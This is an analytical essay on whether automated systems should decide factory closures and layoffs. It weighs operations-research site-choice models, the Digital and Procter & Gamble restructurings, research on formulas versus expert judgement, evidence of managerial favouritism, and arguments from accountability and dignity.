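# Should automated systems decide factory closures and other decisions that cost people their work?

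## How a factory closure is decided and what software already does

A factory closure is the permanent end of production at one of a firm's sites. Firms close factories when demand falls, when new technology makes a plant obsolete, when another site can make the same goods for less, or when acquisitions leave them with more plants than they need. Managers have used software to help make these choices for decades, and it can now take over more of the work. An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision to assist or replace human judgement. Some people would let such a system decide which factory shuts and who loses their job, provided it decides better than managers do. Others would keep the decision with people even then. Still others think that what a firm must pay when it dismisses people, and how far it must bargain with them first,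 matter more than who decides.

A closure is a harder case than most decisions that firms already hand to software. If a stock-ordering program buys too many gaskets, the firm bears the cost. When a firm closes a factory, it gets most of the gain through lower costs, though some may reach customers as lower prices or workers at the remaining plants as safer jobs. Much of the loss falls on others. Displaced workers (people who lose a job because a site closes or a firm cuts staff, not through misconduct) lose their wages and have to look for new work. The town loses customers for its shops and tax revenue for its services. Economists call these losses external costs because they fall on people other than the firm that makes the decision, and a system designed only to find the firm's cheapest plan leaves them out.

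### The decisions inside a closure

A firm has to decide whether to close any factory and, if so, which one (together, the closure decision). It also has to decide which workers lose their jobs (the selection decision), when they leave, and on what terms. Even when a whole site shuts, there is usually a selection decision, because firms usually offer some workers a transfer. A firm that shuts one production line inside a plant also has to choose among the people there.

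These decisions can come months apart. In July 1993 the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that it would close 30 of its 147 plants and cut 13,000 jobs, 12% of its workforce, as the Los Angeles Times' *P&G to Cut 13,000 Jobs, Close Plants* (1993) reported. Half of the cuts were to come from the closures, and the company said it would try to reassign as many of those 6,500 plant workers as it could. Edwin Artzt, the chief executive, said that the company was not ready to identify the plants, but that each would get at least six months' notice. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the company expected to name the locations in November, although executives may well have had a list in July. The terms for individuals came later still. The Pink Sheet's *P&G SHUTTING DOWN THREE MANUFACTURING FACILITIES* described a later round of closings affecting about 1,100 employees,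 whom the company would transfer, retire early or let go with severance, career counselling and retraining.

A firm could automate any one of these parts and leave the rest to people. A closure decision uses data on costs, capacity and demand for whole plants, while a selection decision uses records about individuals, such as their performance and length of service. A system that does well at one may be useless at the other, and evidence about how well software makes one decision is only weak evidence about the other.

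Automation also comes in degrees. The simplest software only reports what is happening. GE Appliances collects data from cameras and sensors in nine plants, and NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes how Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing, can see from headquarters in Kentucky which machines are down and how much the scrapped parts cost. At the next level, software forecasts problems. The same company's system flags a motor that is running hot and may soon fail. More advanced software recommends what to do. Levi's *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision remains with a person"), written for the Russian outlet Kommersant, describes planning tools that Siemens and Nvidia have shown at a working plant in Erlangen, Germany. When an order arrives, the planner proposes ways to fill it, engineers test the options on a digital copy of the factory,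 and a person picks one. At the two highest levels, the system makes the decision itself, either with a person able to stop it before it takes effect or with no person involved.

Machines already make some decisions on the shop floor by themselves. At a GE Appliances plant in Georgia, a camera that detects the wrong gasket on an oven stops that part of the line, and loud music summons the staff. Good estimates that a halted line costs $300 to $500 a minute. Few people mind a machine making this decision, because a worker can fix the gasket and restart the line. A firm that closes a factory can seldom reverse the decision at a reasonable price, because it has sold the equipment and lost the workforce.

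Legislators have begun to write these degrees into law, so far mainly for decisions about individuals. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) explains that California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 bans employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to fire or discipline a worker. An employer may still use one to assist, such as by making a recommendation, but must then provide human oversight and verification and tell the worker about the system. Because the Act concerns firing and discipline, it is much closer to the selection decision than to the choice of which site to shut.

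### How a site-choice model works

The standard tool for choosing which site to close comes from operations research, the use of mathematics to plan the work of organisations. It is much older than today's AI and needs only a few inputs.

Each plant gets a yes-or-no variable, *y*, which is 1 if the plant stays open and 0 if it closes. Each plant also gets a quantity, *x*, the number of units it will make. The firm then supplies three figures per plant: a fixed cost *f*, which it pays for keeping the plant open however little the plant makes; a unit cost *c*, which it pays for every item; and a capacity *K*, the most the plant can produce. Last comes the demand *D* that all the plants together have to meet. The task is to choose every *y* and *x* so as to minimise

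total cost = the sum, over all plants, of (*f* × *y* + *c* × *x*)

under two conditions. The outputs have to add up to *D*, and no plant may make more than *K* × *y*. The second condition ties the two kinds of variable together: a closed plant has *y* = 0, so its capacity drops to zero. The total cost is the model's objective, the quantity that a system minimises or maximises.

Suppose a firm has three plants and faces demand of 200 million units a year. Plants A, B and C can each make 100 million units a year. Their fixed costs are $30 million, $24 million and $20 million, and their unit costs are $0.50, $0.60 and $0.70. One plant alone cannot meet demand, so the firm can either keep all three open or close any one of them, which gives four plans.

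| Plants kept open | Fixed costs | Production costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 54 | 110 | 164 |
| A and C | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| B and C | 44 | 130 | 174 |
| A, B and C | 74 | 110 | 184 |

The cheapest plan keeps A and B, so the model closes C. With all three plants open, the firm would still run A and B at full capacity and leave C idle, because C has the highest unit cost. Closing C saves the 20 it costs to keep it open. C has the lowest fixed cost of the three, however, and a manager who closed the plant with the highest fixed cost would close A, which gives the most expensive two-plant plan.

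The answer also depends heavily on the forecast. If demand were 210 instead of 200, no two plants could meet it and the firm would have to keep all three. A 5% error in the forecast is enough to change the answer from "close C" to "close nothing", and the model's output doesn't show this unless someone runs the model again with a different forecast.

The model represents the people at C only through their wages, which are part of the fixed and unit costs and count as money the firm stops spending. The table would be the same if C were the one large employer in a remote valley and B stood in a city full of vacancies. Suppose each plan also carried a yearly charge for the external cost of the closure. Closing C would remain the cheapest plan only if its charge were below 20, below B's charge plus 6, and below A's charge plus 10. Otherwise the firm would close another plant, or none. Adding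 the charges to the calculation would be easy, but it is hard to put a figure on them and to give the firm a reason to include them.

If a firm has three plants, anyone can list the combinations of open and closed plants by hand. With 33 plants there are more than eight billion combinations, so the firm needs a program called a solver. The solver discards whole groups of combinations once it has shown that none of them can beat the best plan found so far.

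### Two restructurings in the 1990s

In 1987 Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the world's largest computer makers, had 33 plants in 13 countries. It had built them for large machines, but customers were turning to networks of small ones. *Global Supply Chain Management at Digital Equipment Corporation* (Arntzen, Brown and colleagues, 1995) gives an unusually full account of what followed. Before the company had a computer model, three internal groups competed to decide which plant made what, and the plants sent bids to all three and lobbied each for work. The case suggests that human judgement is not necessarily a more careful way to make these decisions than software.

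The model that Digital built was similar to the three-plant example but much larger. It minimised a weighted combination of cost and time. The costs included production, inventory, handling, transport, taxes, customs duties and the fixed charges for plants and production lines. The conditions covered demand, capacity and some countries' rules that a share of a product's value must come from local suppliers. The list has no term for displaced workers or the towns they live in. Users could have made room for one with a feature that let them set a penalty for breaking a given condition. The solver would then either meet the condition or break it and add the penalty to the total.

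A study using the model between April and August 1992 produced an 18-month plan to cut the number of plants from 33 to 12, even though the company expected its output to keep growing. Management accepted the plan. Arntzen and colleagues report that by the spring of 1994, annual manufacturing costs had fallen by $167 million and annual logistics costs by more than $200 million. Most of the savings came from needing less labour and less space, and from selling more through outside distributors, so part of what the company counted as a gain was wages it no longer paid.

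People decided which plants to close, using the model to compare their options. Analysts first found the cheapest network, then tested dozens of alternatives that managers proposed, such as the best network that kept a particular plant. A major study took several hundred runs. Decision makers often chose a plan slightly different from the optimum because of ordering patterns, changes in labour costs or what the authors call "political intangibles". They could see how much more their plan would cost than the optimum, which seems especially useful when people are lobbying for changes.

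On the scale of automation, the software made recommendations for people to decide on. The savings should be treated with some caution because two of the paper's four authors worked at Digital, the team that ran the study also decided which benefits to credit to it, and nobody can say which plants the managers would have closed without the model. Managers may sometimes have reached similar plans on their own. In a smaller 1993 study of Digital's distribution network in the Americas, the best plan the model found was one that managers had already proposed.

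Procter & Gamble restructured at about the same time, but while Digital had just lost some $3 billion, Procter & Gamble expected a record profit of more than $2 billion in the year it announced the 30 closures. Artzt said that people had come to see restructuring as a sign of trouble and that this was "definitely not" the company's situation. He pointed to competition from cheaper store brands. The company also told the Pink Sheet that it had to consolidate its acquisitions, having bought 79 plant sites since 1982 and closed 24, and that it would need fewer factories with common formulas and packaging. Executives supplied these strategic reasons for closing some factories.

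The company used the models to help plan its remaining network. *Blending OR/MS, Judgment, and GIS* (Camm and colleagues, 1997) describes a study of its North American plants and distribution that combined three tools: integer programming, which handles yes-or-no variables like those above; network models, which work out the flow of goods between sites; and a geographical information system, which ties the data to maps. Managers' judgment also played a real part in the work. As a result of the study, the company was cutting the number of its North American plants by almost 20% and saving more than $200 million a year before tax. That figure covers only the company's savings and does not subtract losses elsewhere. The company kept using the approach. In 2004 INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gave it a prize for building such methods into its decisions, and the citation,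 INFORMS's *Procter & Gamble*, includes where to locate manufacturing sites among those decisions.

Both cases concern closure decisions. Neither account describes software that chose which individuals would go.

### What firms automate now

The best figures on the use of software to manage individual workers come from a survey of employers published in February 2025 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on answers from mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers said which of 15 kinds of tool their firms used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% reported at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The OECD summarises the results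 in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

Those numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes programs that allocate shifts or record working time, whether or not they use AI. Tools that evaluate workers come closer to decisions about jobs, and they are rarer outside the United States, with adoption rates of 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan, compared with about 90% in the United States. None of the 15 tools concerns closures or directly concerns whom to dismiss. The nearest is a tool for sanctioning poor performance, which had an adoption rate of 14% across all the countries, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. Mid-level managers seldom decide which factory to shut, so the survey would probably have missed an automated closure decision even if it had included a question about closures.

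About 60% of managers said the tools improved the quality of their decisions, though this is their own opinion and not a measurement. Nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability after a wrong decision (28%), followed by difficulty following the system's logic and poor protection of workers' health (27% each). Nearly 90% said their firm had some safeguard in place, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, but the OECD notes that research is still needed on how well these measures work.

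Only a minority of factories still use AI beyond the level of a single machine. *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (Holmes, 2026), published in Newsweek, cites a Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies with operations in the United States, which found that 29% used AI or machine learning across a facility or a network of facilities. Holmes wants software to retrieve and organise information while a qualified person stays responsible for any important decision.

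Michael Ioffe runs Arist, a company whose AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) interview a client's employees and recommend fixes for its problems. In November 2026 he predicted that within a few years agents would recommend most significant changes at large firms, including layoffs, but that an executive would always make the final call, as Sataua (2026) reports in *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off*. Arist's agents already weigh what employees tell them against their tenure, performance and past engagement scores, the sort of data that would be used to select people for layoffs. Ioffe's forecast is a guess, and he has an obvious interest in it. But companies may already be using AI to choose which individuals to lay off, since current and former Meta employees allege in a lawsuit that the company used AI systems to score and select people.

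Gartner, a research and advisory firm, expects half of all organisations to run AI agents in their IT operations with minimal human involvement by 2030, up from almost none in 2026, according to InfoCom's *Gartner* (2026). It also expects that 40% of companies may demote or switch off autonomous agents by 2027, after incidents expose governance failures, as Exame's *Agentes de IA chegarão a 40% dos aplicativos corporativos* (2026) reports. Restarting a server is a much smaller decision than closing a plant, so these forecasts are weak evidence about closures. Good, at GE Appliances, says the AI in his plants "can outthink me", but he uses it to keep American factories competitive.

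There is no known case of an automated system closing a factory on its own. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because firms rarely publish how they chose which site to close, and if an executive signed the announcement, the public couldn't tell how much of the decision software had made.

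## The case for letting the system decide

In every closure described so far, an executive made the final decision. Some people would let the system make it instead, because they think the executive's involvement makes the decision worse. They argue that people are poor at combining many facts into one judgement, and that executives have their own interests in which plants survive. On this view, the system only has to make better decisions than managers do now.

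### Formulas against experts

The oldest evidence comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In what he called the clinical method, an expert looks over the facts and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, which later writers call mechanical, a fixed rule turns the facts into a score. Meehl went through about 20 studies and found hardly any in which the experts did better, although they often had more information than the rule.

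Later reviews covered far more studies and reached much the same result. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) looked at 136 comparisons and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical forecasts were about 10% more accurate on average. The rule did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The average advantage is modest, but a rule is also cheaper than an expert.

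Much of the advantage comes from consistency. A rule gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. Experts get tired, and they may give a bad sales quarter more weight on Monday than on Friday. Suppose a rule's scores have a correlation of *r* with what later happens, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than chance. An expert applies the same weights, but with random variation from case to case. If *v* is the variance of that random part divided by the variance of the rule's scores, the expert's correlation is

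*r* / √(1 + *v*).

With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, the expert's correlation is about 0.35. The expert knows everything in the rule, but inconsistency lowers the correlation by almost a third.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, brought this finding to a wide audience. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he concluded that "final decisions should be left to formulas, especially in low-validity environments", meaning fields where outcomes are hard to predict. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes how much professionals differ when they judge the same case. Kahneman still wanted people to collect the facts. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he redesigned its recruitment interviews so that interviewers rated six traits separately. The sum of those ratings predicted a soldier's performance much better than the interviewers'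 general impressions had.

All these studies are about individuals, so they are relevant to the selection decision. A firm that wants to keep its most productive workers has to forecast how each will perform, much as a parole board forecasts how a prisoner will behave. The studies are of little use for the closure decision. Firms close few factories and never find out what a closed plant would have earned, so they have almost no past cases from which to work out a rule's weights. A site-choice model instead calculates the cheapest plan, and software is plainly better at that than a manager when there are dozens of plants. But the model needs a demand forecast, and the research on formulas gives some reason to prefer a rule for making it.

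### Managers with a stake in the answer

A firm could get most of these benefits by giving a fair-minded executive better tools. The case for removing the executive altogether depends more on evidence that executives are not impartial, including evidence about closures.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied what managers do when they have less to fear from shareholders. Managers fear hostile takeovers, in which an outsider buys the firm against their wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder to finance. The buyer had to wait three to five years before taking steps such as selling the firm's assets, unless the board had agreed in advance.

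Each of these laws applies to firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their plants are. Two plants in New York face the same local economy, even if one is owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the managers of the Delaware firm became safer in their jobs. If the two plants then fare differently, the local economy can't be the reason.

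Bertrand and Mullainathan used census records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995 and found that plants of protected firms became about 2 percentage points less likely to disappear from a firm's records in a given year, compared with an average rate of about 9%. There was no significant effect in the year before a state passed its law. The fall was 1.1 points in the year the law passed, 2.4 points a year later and 3.5 points after that, as one would expect if the laws were the cause. But these figures count plants that were sold as well as plants that were shut. For shutdowns alone, which are what matter for the closure decision, the fall was about 1 point.

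The protected managers also opened fewer plants, so their firms stayed the same size. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers, while productivity fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers want a quiet life. Closing an old plant means facing the union, laying people off and dealing with the plant's own management, and opening a new one is hard work too.

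If they are right, a system with no unpleasant meetings to avoid would close more plants than managers do. At protected firms like these, it would close about ten more a year for every thousand plants. People who favour automation seldom mention this, but it follows from their best evidence. Some philosophers would even welcome a decision for which nobody had to take the blame. The system would probably also open more plants, though not necessarily in the same towns or for the same workers.

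Competition limits how far managers can act on their own preferences. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied the same laws and found that operating performance dropped significantly in industries with little competition but did not change significantly in competitive ones. A manufacturer in a competitive industry therefore has less to gain from letting an automated system decide.

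Landier, Nair and Wulf (2007), in *Trade-offs in Staying Close*, studied divisions of more than 250 large American firms between 1986 and 1999. They found that divisions in the same state as headquarters were 3.5% less likely to have a layoff, after allowing for size, sales growth and the state of their industry. They had no direct record of layoffs, so they counted one whenever a division's headcount fell by 50 or more in a year, which may include some people who left by choice. Poor sales also led to layoffs less often in nearby divisions than in distant ones. The gap was not explained by how educated a division's workers were, how central it was to the business or how easily it could move people to other jobs. Abraham, Goesaert and Konings (2014), in *Staying Home or Moving Away?*, found that multinational companies also made more frequent or larger job cuts in affiliates far from headquarters.

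An innocent explanation for this is that managers know more about a plant they can visit, and may find ways to fix its problems without dismissing anyone. *Arbitraging Labor Markets* (2026) cites several studies in which being close to headquarters improved decisions, including those about investment in plants. If distant plants suffer because managers know less about them, a system with equally good data on every site might help those plants, but it would have nothing to correct at the nearby ones.

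Landier and colleagues found some support for this explanation, because the gap was larger in industries where information is hard to quantify. But the explanation doesn't fit well with their finding that nearby workers had protection only when headquarters was in a less populated county, where executives are more likely to run into people they have laid off. Share prices also rose more when firms sold a division in their home state than elsewhere, as if investors took the sale as a sign that managers were putting shareholders first. The researchers concluded that information and social ties both mattered, which seems right.

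In *Do Managers Give Hometown Labor an Edge?* (2017), Scott Yonker compared sites belonging to the same firm after a downturn in their industry. Sites near the chief executive's childhood home had fewer cuts to jobs and pay, and firms were less likely to sell them. This favour was stronger in firms where managers faced weak oversight. Favouritism is a more likely explanation than chief executives' special knowledge of their home region, because it is hard to see why that knowledge would matter more in badly governed firms.

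In France, executives did favours for politicians. Many heads of large companies attended the same elite schools as leading politicians and began their careers in the civil service. Marianne Bertrand, Francis Kramarz, Antoinette Schoar and David Thesmar found in *The Cost of Political Connections* (2018) that firms run by connected executives created more jobs and closed fewer plants in politically contested areas, especially around elections. They found little sign that the firms got subsidies or tax breaks in return, so shareholders seem to have paid for executives to help their political friends.

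The anti-takeover and French studies cover closure decisions. The two studies of distance and home towns cover how many jobs each site loses and which sites a firm sells. None of the four covers which individual workers a manager dismisses, a choice in which personal likes and dislikes might matter even more.

### Criteria that an outsider can rerun

These researchers needed data on thousands of plants or divisions to detect favouritism, and they could detect it only on average. Nobody can use their results to prove that a particular executive spared a particular plant because it was near home. The executive may deny it, and may believe the denial.

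In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. In hiring, their main example, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to show what was in a manager's mind. When a firm uses an algorithm, someone has to specify what it should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it should learn from. A court can ask to see all of this. It can also have someone rerun the algorithm with one fact about the applicant changed to see whether the result changes, even when nobody can follow the algorithm's internal workings. Kleinberg and his colleagues stress that the law has to make firms keep the necessary records and hand them over.

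Hiring is similar to the selection decision, so the argument carries over easily. A dismissed worker could ask whether the system would still have chosen her if she had been ten years younger. The argument may be even stronger for closures, because a site-choice model is much easier to read than a hiring algorithm. The three-plant example has only ten inputs, and a union that had them could check in an afternoon that closing plant C saves $20 million a year. The union could also question the inputs, which it can't do with an executive's sense of the company's direction.

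Executives could still favour a plant by changing the inputs. In the same example, raising the demand forecast by 5% would be enough to save it. But the forecast is written down, so someone can later compare it with actual sales. Digital's managers, who often departed slightly from the cheapest plan, could see how much each departure cost. If a firm published that figure, its executives would have to defend their exceptions openly.

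The argument is weaker for AI agents. They may give different answers on different runs, and the reasons they give may not be what produced the recommendation. Sataua reports that Michael Ioffe of Arist says his company's agents will challenge an executive who frames a question to get a particular answer. That would be useful against self-serving managers, but so far it is a seller's claim about his own product.

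### Who wants firms run by AI

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered to automate his own job. He said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, suggested he must mean only parts of the company. Altman answered that he meant "the whole thing", according to the transcript in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

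He presented this partly as a thought experiment. If an AI will one day run OpenAI much better than he does, he asked, what stands in the way now? He was willing to keep the public side of the job and leave the decisions to the AI. He thought the main obstacle was that people trust other people more than they trust an AI, "even if that's irrational". He was talking about running a company in general, which includes deciding which sites to close.

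About eight months later, Altman had changed his mind. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* reports that he told another podcast that people "don't really want an AI CEO", because they want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions. He also said that AI systems struggle with a kind of judgement that people are very good at. The second remark is more damaging, because in 2025 he had treated people's distrust as a prejudice that might fade, and now he was conceding that the machines themselves had a weakness.

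Lukas Petersson's company, Andon Labs, put an AI-run vending machine in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, another AI developer, and went on to open shops and cafés where AI agents make the decisions. Petersson said of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. It is less clear how well such systems manage anything larger, and Petersson himself says they do better with simpler businesses.

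His advice to large companies is to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the firm next to the real one and see where the copy fails. This is a good idea for closures. People would keep making the decisions while the firm recorded which plant the system would have shut and when, so nobody would lose a job because of the experiment. After some years the firm could see whether the system's forecasts had been better than its managers', though it still wouldn't know how the system's plan would have turned out.

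Andon Labs is more cautious with its own staff. An AI agent hired the two full-time workers at its San Francisco shop, but they are legally employees of Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay. When the shop opened, the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," though it added "for now."

### Favouritism, or a rough count of the harm

The argument from managers' bias has a gap. Suppose an executive spares the plant in her home town because she can't face the neighbours. Although this looks like favouritism to shareholders, she can't face the neighbours because she knows what the closure would do to them. The site-choice model doesn't account for that harm, so her embarrassment may be the only reason it affects the decision.

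Her bias works like an extra charge for closing one plant. In the three-plant example, suppose she lives near plant C and treats closing it as if it cost another $25 million a year, while ignoring the harm at A and B. To her, closing C appears to cost $189 million a year and closing B $170 million, so she closes B. A system that ignores all harm closes C. The table compares these choices, in millions of dollars a year, when every closure does $25 million of harm and when closing B does only $5 million because B is in a city with many job vacancies.

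| Choice | Firm's cost | Cost with harm of 25 everywhere | Cost with harm of only 5 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close C (the system) | 164 | 189 | 189 |
| Close B (the executive) | 170 | 195 | 175 |
| Close A | 174 | 199 | 199 |
| Close nothing | 184 | 184 | 184 |

When the harm is the same everywhere, replacing the executive with the system is an improvement, even if the system counts no harm at all. She moves the damage from her own neighbours to somebody else's, and the firm pays 6 more. But when B's workers can easily find other jobs, she makes the best choice of the four, and the system's choice costs 14 more. She may know nothing about the labour market in either place, and is right only because she happens to live where a closure would hurt most.

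The four studies don't show how often that happens. Landier and colleagues found that protection depends on the company's headquarters being in a county with a small population. Workers in small places often do have fewer employers to turn to, but a division elsewhere in the same state could be in a large city. Where chief executives grew up doesn't depend on how hard a closure would hit a town. The French case is the hardest to defend, since a town with a safe seat loses as much from a closure as one with a close election. Managers' sympathies are a poor measure of harm, and they don't protect a struggling town where no executive has ever lived.

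The anti-takeover study is more awkward for supporters of automation. Those managers closed fewer plants overall, rather than just moving closures from one town to another. Bertrand and Mullainathan have good grounds for calling the result inefficient, since productivity fell as well as profit, so the firms lost more than workers gained in wages. But they measured only what happened inside the firms, not what displaced workers lose after a shutdown or what a town loses when its factory closes. Some of the shutdowns the managers avoided might have caused total losses greater than the savings.

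An automated system could account for this harm better than a manager relying on conscience, because it could apply the same charge to every site, regardless of who lives nearby. But someone would have to put that charge into the system's objective, and a firm that keeps most of the savings has little reason to do so. If the firm replaces the executive with the system but leaves the objective unchanged, the system will always close the plant that is cheapest to close, even if it is the one in the remote valley.

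## The case for keeping the decision with people

Even if the system's objective included a fair charge for external costs, many people would still object to letting it decide. They say that somebody has to answer to the workers, that handing the decision to a machine insults them, that closing a factory takes judgement as well as calculation, and that a person can make an exception.

These arguments would fare differently against a perfect system, one whose forecasts were always right and which gave everyone's losses their proper weight. The appeal to exceptions would mostly fail, because the system would already make every exception worth making. The arguments from answerability and dignity would largely still hold, because they don't depend on the system making mistakes. The argument from judgement casts doubt on the idea of a perfect system, because people disagree about the proper weights.

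Almost everything written about keeping decisions with people concerns cases involving one person at a time, such as a prison sentence or a claim for benefits. It therefore applies more easily to choosing which workers lose their jobs than to deciding whether to close a factory.

### Someone who can answer for it

One argument for leaving these decisions to people is that people can be held accountable for them. The best-known statement of it is a page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, which reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

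The evidence for the page's origin is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces it to a photograph that a Twitter user apparently first posted in February 2017. The user said it showed internal training material from 1979 and that a flood destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist had searched for it several times without success. Branch offices apparently often produced documents that nobody archived, so the failed search doesn't show that the page is fake. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud), on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but this may only repeat what was already circulating online. *Don't let machines make decisions* (Swannell) credits it to a manager's presentation instead. The photograph may well be genuine, but it is poor evidence of IBM's policy.

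The reasoning is also incomplete, because an executive who lets a computer close a factory can still lose her own job over it. The firm can therefore hold somebody accountable even if it can't punish the computer. Swannell suspects that people have punishment in mind, since a firm can withhold a bonus from a manager but not from a machine. If so, the argument is about incentives, and a perfect system wouldn't need any. A responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame, is a serious problem when a system gets something wrong, but answerability matters even when nothing has gone wrong.

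A better version of the argument is that a firm owes the people it lays off an explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise. Suppose a worker points out that the firm promised to keep the plant open in return for last year's pay cut. Someone with authority has to change the decision or explain why the promise no longer holds, and a person who only passes on a result can do neither. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to know how institutions make decisions so that they can plan around them and speak up for themselves.

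The most thorough reply is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Huq looked for a general justification for letting people insist that a human decide their case, and found none that worked. He writes about the state, which often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that machine decisions do have reasons behind them, which people supply in advance when they choose what a system should predict and which data it should learn from. Reasons already in the code are also harder to change afterwards than those a person gives for a decision she has already made.

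This reply works well for a site-choice model, because a union can read its costs and forecast. But a worker at plant C might accept every figure and still ask why only the firm's costs count. The reason isn't in the model, but whoever chose the objective could have chosen a different one and can explain that choice to her. Answerability therefore requires a person to take responsibility for the objective and for the decision to follow the result, even if a model does the calculation.

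Requiring a person to sign off on an automated decision is not enough to keep the decision with people. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use generative AI for rulings on unemployment benefits. The system recommends a ruling based on the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee signs it if she agrees. The aim is to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagrees, she has to revise the ruling, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, and agreeing is less trouble than disagreeing. A referee in that position may have few reasons of her own for the ruling, and the same may be true of an executive who approves a factory closure this way.

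### Dignity and the duties of a role

Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that even if an AI system always reaches the same conclusion as human experts, using it can degrade both the person whose life it changes and the person who would otherwise have decided.

Susienka starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve as moral agents, whatever their merits. To show a defendant this respect, a judge has to understand what the sentence will mean for the defendant's life and endorse it as her own decision. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A computer can produce the same sentence, but she thinks it can't bear the weight because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A judge who only reads out the computer's result doesn't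 bear it either.

A person who hands over a decision also loses a chance to question it. Susienka follows the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies begin to fail when people stop feeling effective responsibility for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may begin to wonder whether the law is right, and automation removes that occasion for doubt. The same could be true of an executive who has to tell 400 people that their plant is closing. In Susienka's view, her discomfort is part of doing the job properly, though supporters of automation count her wish to avoid that meeting as a bias.

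Huq doubts that people are always better off with a human decision-maker. That person may be a powerful stranger who discusses their failings in public or dislikes them, and an impersonal process may be easier to bear. He suggests that wanting a human to decide may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which today's children may not share. He also argues that "dignity" is too vague to settle much, citing a survey that found Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses.

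His reply defeats the claim that any human decision is more respectful than any machine decision, but Susienka doesn't make that claim. A rushed or indifferent judge fails her test too, and she accepts that someone with long experience of biased officials might reasonably prefer a machine. The difficulty for her is that many layoffs already fail the test. A firm that dismisses people by email, after a consultant has ranked them, shows them little recognition without any help from AI. (She also lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, although his article argues against one.)

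She goes too far in arguing that people deserve a judgement about their own case because probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". Research comparing formulas with experts contradicts this claim about probability. Huq points out that a machine can use facts about the individual, and that human experts also generalise from other people. Her argument doesn't need the claim, because recognition concerns how people treat someone, not how accurately they predict that person's behaviour.

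This argument requires a relationship that already carries duties, such as the one between a doctor and a patient. Managers have some duties of this kind to workers, especially after long service or explicit promises, but they also have conflicting duties to shareholders. Susienka expects that decisions about liberty, health and relationships will most need protection, and she doesn't mention jobs.

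The Catholic Church argues for keeping such decisions with people. Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical (a formal papal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026. Leo XIII had issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers, on the same date in 1891. Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) explains that the new encyclical develops the Church's social teaching in light of AI, placing new questions about dignity, labour and the common good in a tradition that runs from *Rerum Novarum* through *Centesimus Annus* and *Laudato Si'*.

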